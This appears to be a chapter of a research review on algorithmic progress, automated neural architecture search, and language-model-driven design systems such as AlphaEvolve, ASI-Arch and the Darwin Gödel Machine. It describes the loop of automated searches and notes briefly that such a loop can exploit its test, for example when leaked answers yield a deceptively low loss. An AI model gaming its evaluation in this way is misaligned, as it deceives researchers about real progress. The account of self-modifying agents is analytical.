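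To compare methods across a range of sizes, Gundlach and colleagues next trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million. According to Epoch AI, the runs used between 10¹³ and 10¹⁸ FLOP, with the LSTM runs all below 10¹⁷. They measured reducible loss, which is the part of the loss above an estimated floor of 1.9. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5.

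The transformer's advantage grew with scale because its loss fell faster with each increase in compute. Most other improvements did not gain a larger advantage with scale. A "retro" transformer, without four refinements introduced after 2017, improved with scale at almost the same rate as a modern one, so the refinements saved a roughly constant proportion of compute. The difference between two common optimisers, Adam and SGD, did not depend on scale either.

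A better way to divide compute between parameters and data, published in 2022, helped more at larger scale, because the old rule was nearly right for small compute budgets and got worse as budgets grew. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this effect from the scaling laws instead of training new models.

They then extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the compute of a typical notable model in 2023. At that size, the switch to transformers cuts the compute needed by a factor of 352, the better division by 3.7, and everything else by 2.6. The total reduction is about 3,360-fold, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better methods might have cut the compute needed by a factor of only 20, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware over ten years.

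This makes a yearly rate of algorithmic progress hard to interpret. Suppose a developer trains larger and larger sparse transformers without changing the method. Their efficiency appears to improve by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers. Both figures are correct, but the 63% yearly gain comes from increasing scale rather than from any new method.

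The size of the effect is much less certain than its existence. Extending the curves to 2023 budgets means extrapolating by about five orders of magnitude from the largest LSTM runs. Researchers have spent far more time learning to train large transformers than large LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might close part of the gap. The total is also 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000, and the experiments leave out post-training. Epoch AI notes that models improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain by scale-dependent methods.

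*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) also supports the distinction between improvements that work at any scale and those that need scale. It tested several methods on small language models of two sizes. Methods expected in advance to work at any scale reduced the compute needed by up to a factor of 3.5. Those expected to need scale made the smaller model worse and had almost no net effect on the larger one. The paper also estimates from the original 2017 translation experiments that transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 20 to 50. That range falls between Gundlach and colleagues' small-scale results and their estimate of 77 at the compute of a typical notable model from 2017.

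### If training compute stopped growing

A method that saves compute only in large training runs cannot replace large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme model:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here C is the capability of the resulting AI system, T is training compute and A is the quality of the available methods. The term min(A, T) means whichever of A and T is smaller, so better methods help only as far as there is enough compute to use them. The usual assumption is simply C = A × T. The units in this example are arbitrary:

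| Methods (A) | Training compute (T) | Usual model, A × T | Scale-dependent model, min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

In the second row, automated researchers have made methods a hundred times better while compute has stayed the same. The usual model predicts a hundredfold gain in capability, and the scale-dependent one predicts none. In the third row, compute has grown tenfold and capability a hundredfold. An analyst who credited better methods with the part of the gain that compute doesn't explain would report a tenfold improvement in methods, even though they are the same as in the second row.

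Cunningham and colleagues also suggest why the real situation may be less restrictive. Researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because growing compute made those methods the ones worth finding. Economists call this directed technical change, meaning that inventors work on whatever their circumstances reward. If the supply of chips were fixed, human or AI researchers would have a reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do.

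Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Growing scale cannot explain the gain, because GPT-2 is tiny by current standards and the target loss stayed fixed. Part of the gain may come from faster code, which saves time without reducing the number of operations. Still, the rate is much faster than Gundlach and colleagues' small-scale experiments suggest, and it makes the extreme version of the model look too pessimistic.

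### Better data

The unexplained remainder also includes better training data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that data accounts for a large part of it. Qwen3, a family of Chinese models, has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, whereas Qwen3 was trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions. Companies also pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write problems and worked answers. Scale AI and Surge AI, two of the firms that organise this work, each had revenue of about $1 billion.

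Millidge based this on experience in the field and offered little systematic evidence, but proposed training old and new model designs on old and new datasets to see which change matters more. Patel and Han (2026) ran such an experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took a published model recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Loss on different datasets is not comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

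Newer data saved a factor of 12.0 and newer model recipes a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, about two-thirds of the gain came from data. Changing both at once saved a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years. Multiplying the separate gains gives 44, so the two overlap here too.

This is good support for Millidge's claim at small scale, but the result may not hold at the frontier, because a small network has little capacity to spare for useless text and so benefits more from careful filtering. Patel and Han also point out that many advances in model design let developers use more compute rather than save it, by keeping very large training runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory. The experiment stopped at 10¹⁹ FLOP, so it captured almost none of their benefit. It also left out synthetic data, expert-written problems and reinforcement learning, which are central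 to Millidge's argument.

If better data explains much of past progress, the choice between scaling and automated design becomes less clear. Paying experts to write more problems is more like buying an extra input than inventing a method. Filtering web text is design work, and it is easy to automate because a program can train small models on differently filtered text and compare their scores. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made this point to Patel and Han, who agree that automated research might greatly speed up such improvements. However, most of the datasets they tested were selections from the same collection of web pages, and there is a limit to how much filtering can improve a fixed collection.

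### Why AI researchers might not follow the same pattern

The shares of past progress attributed to compute and to better methods depend on how fast each one grew. Compute has the larger share partly because companies bought so much more of it. If compute had stayed constant for a decade, all of that decade's progress would have come from better methods, even if progress was slow. The historical shares are therefore a poor guide to how much progress better methods could produce on their own.

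These studies are also a poor guide to what produces better methods, because training compute, experimental compute and research staff all grew quickly over the same years and their effects are hard to separate. Whitfill and colleagues assume in their main forecast that experimental compute determines the pace of progress, in which case halving the growth of compute would halve the growth of time horizons. When they also gave human researchers a role, the reduction was still about 45%. But AI systems could make research labour grow far faster than the supply of chips, and nothing like that happened in the years these studies cover.

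Much depends on how large an experiment researchers need to recognise a good idea. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 pretraining innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used to develop each. About half could have been developed with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or with only eight H100 chips. The compute used for the more demanding innovations doubled each year.

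Small trials can also mislead. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." The opposite mistake may be worse, because a researcher who tests a method in a small run will probably discard it if its benefits appear only at large scale. AI systems doing research with a fixed supply of chips could generate and screen far more ideas than people do, but they could test only a few at the scale where methods like the transformer show most of their advantage.

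## Experiments with automated search that does not use language models

Researchers were using programs to search for neural network designs well before language models could write useful code. Google ran most of the best-known experiments, from 2016 onwards. They cover architectures and learning rules, the first two parts of Clune's programme for AI-generating algorithms. The searches found useful designs, but people had often done much of the design work already when they decided what the program could search through.

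### The three parts of a search

*Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) divides any such search into three parts. The search space is the set of designs the program can try. The search method is the rule for choosing the next candidate. The evaluation method scores each candidate, usually by training it and measuring its accuracy on examples not used in training.

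Short trials can mislead this kind of search too. Li and Talwalkar retrained four image networks that one search method had found. The network that was best after 100 passes over the training data was the worst after 600.

Architecture search became a mainstream topic after Zoph and Le trained one network to design others (*Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, 2016). This network, the controller, chose settings for an image classifier, such as the size and number of filters in each layer, one at a time. Their program then built and trained the classifier and used its accuracy as the reward for training the controller.

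The controller designed 12,800 networks for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The search ran on 800 GPUs for three to four weeks, according to *Neural Architecture Search* (2018), a survey by Elsken, Metzen and Hutter. Its best network had an error rate of 4.47%. Zoph and Le then made every layer wider by hand, which enlarged the network from 7.1 million to 37.4 million parameters and cut the error to 3.65%. The best hand-designed network at the time had an error of 3.46%. The search therefore came close to matching human designers, but it relied heavily on making the network larger.

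The results on language were better. The search found a design with a perplexity of 62.4 on a small collection of news text, compared with 66.0 for the previous best. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so at 62.4 the model's predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among 62 equally likely words.

### Regularised evolution

Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, replaced the controller with a simple evolutionary search. Suppose a design has three slots, each of which holds a small convolution, a large convolution or a pooling step (which summarises each small patch of an image). The program starts with five random designs and trains them all. The accuracies here are invented:

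| Design, oldest first | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Small | Small | Pooling | 88% |
| B | Large | Pooling | Pooling | 84% |
| C | Small | Large | Small | 90% |
| D | Pooling | Pooling | Small | 81% |
| E | Large | Small | Pooling | 87% |

One cycle of the search then goes as follows:

1. The program draws three designs at random, say A, D and E.
2. It picks the most accurate of the three, A, as the parent. C is better but was not in the draw.
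3. It copies A and makes one random change, such as replacing the small convolution in slot 2 with a large one. The result is a new design, F.
4. It trains F from scratch and measures its accuracy, say 91%.
5. It adds F to the population and removes A, the oldest design, even though A was more accurate than B, D and E.

The next cycle removes B, and the one after that removes C. When the search ends, the program returns the most accurate design it trained, even if it had removed that design earlier.

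Earlier versions of the method removed the worst design instead of the oldest. Because training is partly random, a mediocre design could get a lucky score and then be copied and modified for the rest of the search. When every design is eventually removed, an architecture lasts only if its copies also score well when the program retrains them.

Real and colleagues used a population of 100 networks, sampled 25 at a time and trained 20,000 in total, which took 450 GPUs about a week. The search could change the operations inside a small module, called a cell, and the connections between them. People chose almost everything else in advance, including the list of possible operations, the number of steps in a cell, how cells fit together and the size of the final network.

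The resulting network, AmoebaNet-A, reached 82.8% accuracy on ImageNet. The best hand-designed network of similar size in the comparison reached 81.5%, although its training recipe may have differed too. Enlarging AmoebaNet-A to more than five times as many parameters raised its accuracy to 83.9%. The gains from search and scale were therefore about the same size, and they added together.

### Cheaper searches and the random-search test

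These searches trained every candidate from scratch and then discarded its parameters. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan and colleagues, 2018) introduced ENAS, a program that instead trained one large network containing every candidate. To score a candidate, ENAS switched on only that candidate's connections and reused their existing parameters. The search took less than 16 hours on a single GPU, less than a thousandth of the computation the earlier searches needed.

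*DARTS* (Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018) removed the need to pick candidates one at a time. If a connection could be either a convolution or a pooling step, DARTS computes both and adds the results in adjustable proportions, say 60% and 40%. It improves the proportions gradually, much as ordinary training improves parameters, then keeps the options with the largest proportions.

Li and Talwalkar compared these methods with two forms of random search. The first picked designs at random, trained them briefly and repeatedly gave more training to the best quarter. The second also picked designs at random but scored them with shared parameters, as ENAS did. The results on CIFAR-10, including figures they collected from earlier papers, were:

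| How the program chose designs | Cost (GPU-days) | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution (AmoebaNet-B) | 3,150 | 2.55% |
| Reinforcement learning (NASNet-A) | 2,000 | 2.65% |
| Gradual adjustment (DARTS, rerun) | 10 | 2.78% |
| At random, with shared parameters | 9.7 | 2.85% |
| Reinforcement learning with shared parameters (ENAS, rerun) | 6 | 2.91% (best run) |
| At random, with early stopping | 9 | 3.03% |

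The gap between DARTS and the better random search is 0.07 percentage points, or seven of the 10,000 test photographs. On the news text, random search with shared parameters got a perplexity of 55.5 and DARTS got 55.7, though a second run of the random search did worse, at 56.5. A hand-designed network did better than all of them, with 54.4.

Earlier papers had made random search look worse than it was by trying too few random designs. The ENAS paper compared its result with a single random design, and the DARTS paper used 24 on CIFAR-10. Li and Talwalkar tried more than 700 with about the same compute as DARTS. They also found that none of 12 recent conference papers on architecture search came with everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

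Random search did well because people had filled the search space with good designs. In *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019) trained 214 random designs from the DARTS space. Their accuracy on CIFAR-10 averaged 97.03% and ranged from 96.18% to 97.56%. The paper also compared eight search methods with random designs on five image datasets, and in 13 of the 40 cases the chosen designs were worse on average than the random ones. The training recipe mattered much more than the search. Going from the simplest recipe to the most elaborate one added over three percentage points, while the largest gain from search on CIFAR-10 was 0.69.

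This weakened the claim that machines had learned to design networks. A program that picks from a set of good designs will return a good one however it picks, so most of the credit belongs to whoever put the set together. The search method can still matter. In the experiments by Real and colleagues, evolution beat random search under identical conditions. *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* (2019) found that on another standard set of designs, random search with 2,000 trials reached 93.66% accuracy, when the best possible was 94.18%. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a review of 1,000 papers, notes that random search is strong in highly engineered search spaces but some studies found it weak in large ones. Even so, *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) reports that random search often matches or beats more structured methods for the same compute.

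### AutoML-Zero

Automated design gets a fairer test when people have not already filled the search space with good answers. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) gave an evolutionary search 65 mathematical operations, most at high-school level, and a population of empty programs. The search had to invent both the model and the way it learned. People fixed only the outline of each program, which had one function to set up the memory, another to make predictions and a third to learn from each example in turn.

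Good programs are extremely rare in such a space. Only about one random program in ten million was acceptable even for fitting a straight-line relationship. Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on that problem, and its advantage grew on harder ones.

In one experiment, the search rediscovered a two-layer neural network and backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how each parameter contributed to an error. The researchers had made this easier by allowing only the operations that such a network needs. In a less restricted experiment, the search looked for programs that could tell pairs of CIFAR-10 image classes apart. The best program was 84.06% accurate, compared with 82.22% for a hand-designed two-layer network. This program added noise to its inputs and accumulated its weights during training, both of which resemble techniques that people already used.

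The advantage carried over to larger images and to three other datasets, but the result was compared with a very simple network, and the search space could not express convolution. The experiment used 10,000 processor cores for about five days. At the reported speed of thousands of programs per second on each core, that amounts to roughly 10¹³ candidates. The search arrived at something close to the neural networks of the 1980s, with some later refinements. Searching from scratch is possible, but the early steps alone take a great deal of computation.

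### Searching for a better transformer

A cheaper approach is to start from a good human design. David So and colleagues did this in 2019 with the Evolved Transformer, filling the first population with copies of the ordinary transformer. The resulting design combined attention with convolution and beat the original on four translation benchmarks, as *AutoTrans* (2020) describes. *Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021) puts the cost of the search at up to $150,000, and reports that a method similar to DARTS found a slightly better design in three of four comparisons for about $1,250 per search. Google used the Evolved Transformer in its 2020 chatbot Meena, which had 2.6 billion parameters, but the large language models that followed mostly used plainer transformers.

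*Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021) gave the search more freedom. It could rewrite the transformer's program at the level of basic operations such as addition and multiplication, but could not change the optimiser or the way text enters the network. This search also began with copies of the transformer, because 78% of random programs broke down within five minutes of training. It scored candidates by how well they predicted text after a fixed amount of training, equivalent to one chip running for a day. Stopping weak candidates early reduced the average to 1.1 chip-hours, or about 27,500 chip-hours in total for some 25,000 candidates.

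Most of the gain came from two changes. The transformer uses a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The search added a step that squares the result, so 3 becomes 9. It also added a small convolution to the attention mechanism. This convolution blends the numbers computed for each token with those of the two tokens before it.

In tests by So and colleagues, Primer's compute savings grew with the amount of training. A version with 500 million parameters used 4.2 times less compute to match a standard model, and a version with 1.9 billion used a third of the compute to match a model similar to a small GPT-3. The tests covered several codebases and datasets, but the largest model was about 90 times smaller than the full GPT-3.

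The search had scored candidate models with only about 35 million parameters, and some of the changes it found were not useful. Making some layers much wider helped a great deal at that size but less in larger models. Another change generally made results worse, and multiplying some internal values by −1.12 made no difference. People ran the tests that identified the two useful changes.

### Searching for optimisers

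In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) searched for a new optimiser and found Lion, which is short enough for a person to read. For each parameter, training calculates a gradient, which shows how the loss would change if the parameter increased. *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025) explains that Lion mixes the current gradient with a running average of earlier ones, keeps only the sign of the mixture and moves the parameter by a fixed amount. If the average is 0.4, the current gradient is −0.1 and the mixture is nine parts average to one part current gradient, the mixture equals 0.35. Its sign is positive, so Lion lowers the parameter by one step, the same step it would take if the mixture were 35.

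Lion needs less memory than Adam, the usual choice, because it stores one running average per parameter instead of two. It cut the compute needed to pretrain an image classifier by a factor of up to 5, and to train image-generating models by a factor of up to 2.3. On language models, it performed similarly to Adam or better, but Chen and colleagues identify cases where the improvement was small or not statistically significant. The search that found Lion judged candidates on small stand-in tasks, and *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) warns that an optimiser found this way needs careful checking at other model sizes.

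Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network, VeLO, to act as an optimiser. People chose the network's structure and the tasks it trained on, and training found its parameters. The training took 4,000 TPU-months, equivalent to running one of Google's AI chips for 333 years. The researchers reported that VeLO, with no settings to tune, trained models at least four times as fast as a tuned Adam on half of their test tasks and over 16 times as fast on 14%.

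These gains did not hold up well on an independent set of tasks. When *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023) tested VeLO on them, the optimizer was no faster than its competitors at reducing the training loss. The paper also points out that a user has to tell VeLO in advance how many steps the training will last. VeLO is a reason for caution about automated design in general, because putting much more compute into a search did not guarantee a result that worked outside the tasks its designers chose.

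### A discovered rule for reinforcement learning

A stronger, more recent result is a learning rule that a program at Google DeepMind found. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) presented the rule in *Nature*. In 2020, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues) had still described it as an open question whether a program could find alternatives to reinforcement learning's basic concepts.

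An agent in a video game usually learns by predicting quantities that people have defined, such as its future score. In this experiment, people chose the games and the general form of the agent's outputs, but left some of the predictions without a predefined meaning. A second network produced the targets for those predictions and the rule for updating the agent, and it was trained so that agents using its rule would perform better. Some of the predictions turned out to anticipate large rewards and how uncertain the agent's future choices would be.

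*Paper Notes: Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) reports that the rule scored 13.86 on a set of Atari games, where 1 is human level, and beat earlier hand-designed rules. It also worked on three unfamiliar sets of games, which is better evidence than the Atari score because the search had learned from Atari. A version that learned from a wider range of games did better still, which suggests that this kind of search can itself scale. Such search has not been shown to help with training language models, where reinforcement learning works on rather different problems. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, also note a severe lack of comparisons between ways of finding such rules, the same weakness that Li and Talwalkar found in architecture search.

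### Which discoveries developers adopted

The most widely used discovery is probably a small one, a replacement for ReLU called Swish that bends smoothly instead of having a sharp corner at zero. Prajit Ramachandran, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le found it in 2017 with an automated search over simple formulas. Noam Shazeer later combined it by hand with a gate, which multiplies one set of numbers by another, to make SwiGLU. Meta's Llama models and many others use SwiGLU. However, other researchers had already proposed essentially the same function under a different name, so the search mainly drew attention to it.

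Some models, including Nvidia's Nemotron-4, use Primer's squared ReLU. SwiGLU remained more common, although squared ReLU beat it in tests by So and colleagues. Google used Lion to train the system that predicts clicks on its search advertisements. Adam variants remained standard among language model developers, and when Moonshot AI changed optimiser for Kimi K2, it chose a version of the human-designed Muon. VeLO and AutoML-Zero's programs have had no comparable use.

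Little of the known progress in large language models therefore came from these searches. This is evidence that automated design has not yet replaced human designers. It is weaker evidence about the future, because most of the searches used small models, and a company that found something better at full scale might not publish it.

Recent work tends to improve particular parts of existing designs. *Structure Aware Neural Architecture Search for Mixture of Experts* (2026) applies search to sparse models, and *DASH* (2026) searches for good combinations of standard attention and kinds that need less computation. The DASH search takes minutes on a single GPU. People still usually have to build the search space by hand for each new task. Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, gave that job to language models, which found good designs quickly but soon stopped finding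 better ones. A conventional search over the space they had built then found better designs.

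## Experiments in which language models design AI systems

Google's evolutionary searches could make only the kinds of changes that people had listed in advance, and mostly selected those changes at random. A language model can read the code for an existing design and rewrite any part of it, drawing on what it has learned from papers and other people's programs. Systems that use language models this way have made parts of Google's computing measurably faster. They have also produced new network architectures, but researchers have tested those mostly in small models.

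### How the loop works

Most of these systems repeat four steps:

1. A program picks an earlier design from an archive, often with a few others for comparison, and collects their test scores.
2. A language model reads them and writes a changed version.
3. An automatic test runs the new version and scores it.
4. The archive stores the new version with its score, so that later rounds can build on it.

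This is evolutionary search with changes proposed by a language model instead of made at random. Most random changes to a working program break it or have no effect, whereas a language model's changes usually have some rationale. The model can also respond to results, for instance by suggesting why the last design trained badly.

People still supply the starting code and the test, and the loop improves whatever the test measures, even if that isn't what they wanted. For example, a network whose input accidentally includes the token it is supposed to predict will get a very low loss but be useless. One of the systems below therefore discards any design whose loss is more than 10% lower than the baseline's, assuming that the answer has leaked into the input.

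### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) is the best-documented example. A user provides a program, which can be very crude, marks the blocks of code that may change and writes a function that scores the result. In each round, AlphaEvolve draws a parent program and several others from its database and puts them into a prompt with their scores. Two Gemini models reply with edits, each specifying a passage of code and its replacement. Gemini 2.0 Flash is faster and supplies more ideas, while Gemini 2.0 Pro is stronger and supplies better ones.

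AlphaEvolve then applies the edits and runs the scoring function, starting with easy tests so that it can drop bad candidates early. Its database keeps a variety of programs so that one early success does not crowd out the others.

One example in the paper is an image classifier made of three blocks of layers. The language model doubled the number of blocks to six to give the network more capacity, and replaced the Adam optimiser with a version that uses weight decay to discourage memorising. An experienced engineer might well have suggested the same, but AlphaEvolve can try thousands of such edits and keep the ones that work.

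Google applied the system to its own infrastructure:

| Target | Reported gain | Status in the 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix-multiplication code for training Gemini | 23% faster on average, which cut total training time by 1% | In use |
| Assigning jobs to machines in data centres | 0.7% of Google's computing capacity recovered | In use |
| Attention code for a transformer that serves users | 32% faster | Test result |
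| Arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chips | Unnecessary bits removed | Part of an upcoming chip |

The first gain came from a rule for choosing how a chip divides up the multiplication of large grids of numbers. The chip splits the grids into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the grids and the details of the chip. AlphaEvolve developed the rule using half of a collection of grid shapes from real work, and the researchers tested it on the other half. The rule leaves the mathematics unchanged, and the researchers timed it on the real chips, so they didn't need to assume that a result from a small model would hold in a large one.

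The saving is small compared with the growth in compute. A 23% speed-up that shortens training by 1% implies that this code took up about 5% of the total time. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a 1% saving equals a little over two days of growth. However, the saving applies to every training run that uses the code, and finding the speed-up took days, where engineers would have needed several months (or weeks, according to Google DeepMind's 2025 announcement, *AlphaEvolve*). Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and say that feeding them into the next version of AlphaEvolve takes months.

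The scheduling problem arises because a machine that has run out of memory may still have idle processors that no job can use. AlphaEvolve wrote a short formula that ranks the available machines for each new job. Google tested the formula in a simulator on workloads that the search had not used, then introduced it in all its data centres, where measurements confirmed the gain. The survey *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026) compares several systems that use language models to improve computing infrastructure and finds that only AlphaEvolve's scheduling study reports use in production.

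The circuit change was less impressive, because Google's other design tools independently caught the same unnecessary bits. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that engineers were regularly using the system to design the next generation of chips, and that the payments company Klarna had doubled the training speed of one of its largest transformers while improving the model's quality. That gain is far larger than Gemini's 1%, perhaps because Google's engineers had already heavily optimised their code.

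AlphaEvolve can also find things that experts have missed. It discovered a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best comparable method, which dated from 1969. AlphaEvolve automates proposing and testing solutions, but such results can still require a good deal of human work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months uncovering hidden constraints in their problems and working out which scores would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

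### New architectures

ASI-Arch is a more direct test of whether language models can design neural networks. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses it to search for better forms of linear attention. Ordinary attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. Linear attention instead updates a fixed-size summary of the earlier text at each token, so the computation only doubles. The hard part is deciding what to keep in the summary. The search started from DeltaNet, a design by human researchers.

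ASI-Arch uses separate sets of language-model prompts to propose an architecture and write its code, to train and debug it, and to analyse the results. When proposing an architecture, the language model can use about 150 notes drawn from 100 research papers. Each candidate's score gives equal weight to its loss, its benchmark results, and another language model's rating of its novelty, efficiency and elegance.

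The search tried 1,773 designs in networks with 20 million parameters, each trained on a billion tokens. Of these, 1,350 beat DeltaNet. The researchers tested about 150 of them at 340 million parameters, and 105 beat the existing designs there (the paper's first version counted 106). They then trained five at 1.3 billion parameters on 15 billion tokens. The whole project took about 20,000 GPU-hours. At the largest size, the results were:

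| Design | Average accuracy, 14 benchmarks | Training speed (tokens per second) | Peak memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 51.04% | 5,063 | 11.4 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 50.46% | 4,959 | 11.5 |
| Mamba2 | 51.38% | 4,476 | 11.3 |
| Five ASI-Arch designs | 51.11–52.01% | 3,426–4,168 | 16.3–22.8 |

ASI-Arch's best design beat DeltaNet's average score by 0.97 percentage points. That was nearly three times the lead over DeltaNet held by Mamba2, the strongest human-designed alternative in the comparison. The difference is still small, and the benchmarks are noisy. For example, Gated DeltaNet, which people developed as an improvement on DeltaNet, had a lower average than DeltaNet, mostly because it scored 6.6 points lower on a single test of yes-or-no questions. That test alone lowered its average by 0.47 points, about half of ASI-Arch's lead over DeltaNet.

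The new designs also trained 18–32% more slowly than DeltaNet and needed 42–99% more memory. Because every model trained on the same number of tokens, the slower ones got more computing time. DeltaNet could have trained on 48% more text in the time the slowest ASI-Arch design took, so the new designs might lose part of their advantage if every model got the same computing time.

The first version of the paper, which called the work an "AlphaGo moment", claimed a scaling law for scientific discovery because the number of successful designs rose steadily with compute. The revised version describes the same trend as nearly linear. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if a constant share of candidates passes a fixed threshold, the total rises linearly even when later candidates are no better than earlier ones. Here the first threshold was low enough that 76% of candidates passed. A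 real scaling law for discovery would predict how good the best design will be after a given number of experiments. Xu and colleagues do report that the raw loss and benchmark scores of the top 50 designs kept improving throughout the search.

The designs relied heavily on human ideas. A language model traced 48.6% of the ideas in the 105 successful designs to the research papers, 44.8% to the system's own earlier experiments and 6.6% to neither. The best designs mostly combined gates and convolutions, which human designers already used. But the rules that the system drew from these designs also improved other families of linear-attention model, by between 0.14 and 2.05 points at 340 million parameters. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) reports an architecture search with the same counts of 1,773 and 105, and extends the approach to training data and training algorithms.

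A later experiment avoids some of these problems. In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) used 16 copies of GPT-6 Astra, each with instructions based on a different field, such as dynamical systems or streaming algorithms. The copies kept private notes but shared their results. In each of 80 rounds, a formula chose which copy would propose the next idea, favouring those with recent successes but sometimes choosing others. Two AI reviewers could reject a proposal before it used any training compute.

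The researchers gave every design the same training compute, so designs that used more compute per token trained on less text. They rejected any design that took more than 1.2 times as long per training step as the baseline, Gated DeltaNet-2. The best design added a second, simpler memory to the baseline's main one. The search used networks with 150 million parameters. The design also beat the baseline in every category of test at 1.3 billion parameters, in a run that took nearly 60 times as much compute. This is better evidence than ASI-Arch's that a gain can persist through some scaling, but training Grok 4 took about 600,000 times as much compute as the larger run.

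The results also depended on how people organised the search. Without the different backgrounds, the search stopped improving early. When the researchers scored candidates only on how well they predicted text, the improvements carried over less consistently to other tests.

No leading model yet seems to have a publicly known architecture that language models found by search, though a company might keep one secret. The clearest use of automated design in a leading model is still AlphaEvolve's faster code for Gemini. Developers are also trying more ambitious approaches. doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) describes an agent that inspects a network and changes its data, objective, update rule or architecture during training.

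### Agents that redesign agents

Another group of systems redesigns the scaffold around a neural network without changing the network itself. This search is much cheaper, because testing a new scaffold takes only calls to an existing model. *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024), whose co-authors include Clune, introduced Meta Agent Search. A language model reads an archive of earlier agents, describes a new one and writes it as a Python function. The model reviews its design twice for novelty, then runs it on sample problems and makes up to five attempts to fix any errors. The new agent and its score then go into the archive.

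The best agents designed by a language model scored 79.4 out of 100 on a reading comprehension test, compared with 65.8 for the best hand-designed agent. On a set of mathematics problems, the scores were 53.4% and 39.0%. These are large gains from changing the scaffold. However, *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) found that showing the designer all the earlier agents worked worse than showing it none, and that on most datasets the improvement did not justify the cost of the search.

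The designer in Meta Agent Search stays the same, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Clune also helped to develop, lets a coding agent edit its own code. The name refers to a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. Instead of requiring a proof, *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) has an agent from an archive produce a modified copy of itself, then tests the copy on programming tasks. The system keeps working copies in the archive even if they are not the best so far, because a mediocre agent may have better descendants.

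The agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. It gained better tools for editing files and ways to compare several attempted solutions. The first agent was deliberately simple, so some of the improvement came from adding features that people had already built into other agents.

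The Darwin Gödel Machine is a form of recursive self-improvement, since a better coding agent may also be better at editing itself. It is a limited form because the agent cannot change the rules for choosing parents or maintaining the archive. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes a later system, Hyperagents, which relaxes this restriction by also letting the agent edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which improves the rules by selecting agents based on how well their descendants do.

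Changing the scaffold doesn't change the underlying model's parameters. The model has the same knowledge and makes the same predictions from the same input, and a better scaffold only makes better use of them. The search can therefore test a new scaffold directly on a full-sized model, instead of relying on small trials whose results might not hold at larger scale. It is unclear whether the scaffold will still help the next model, which may not need the same techniques.

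### Systems that run whole research projects

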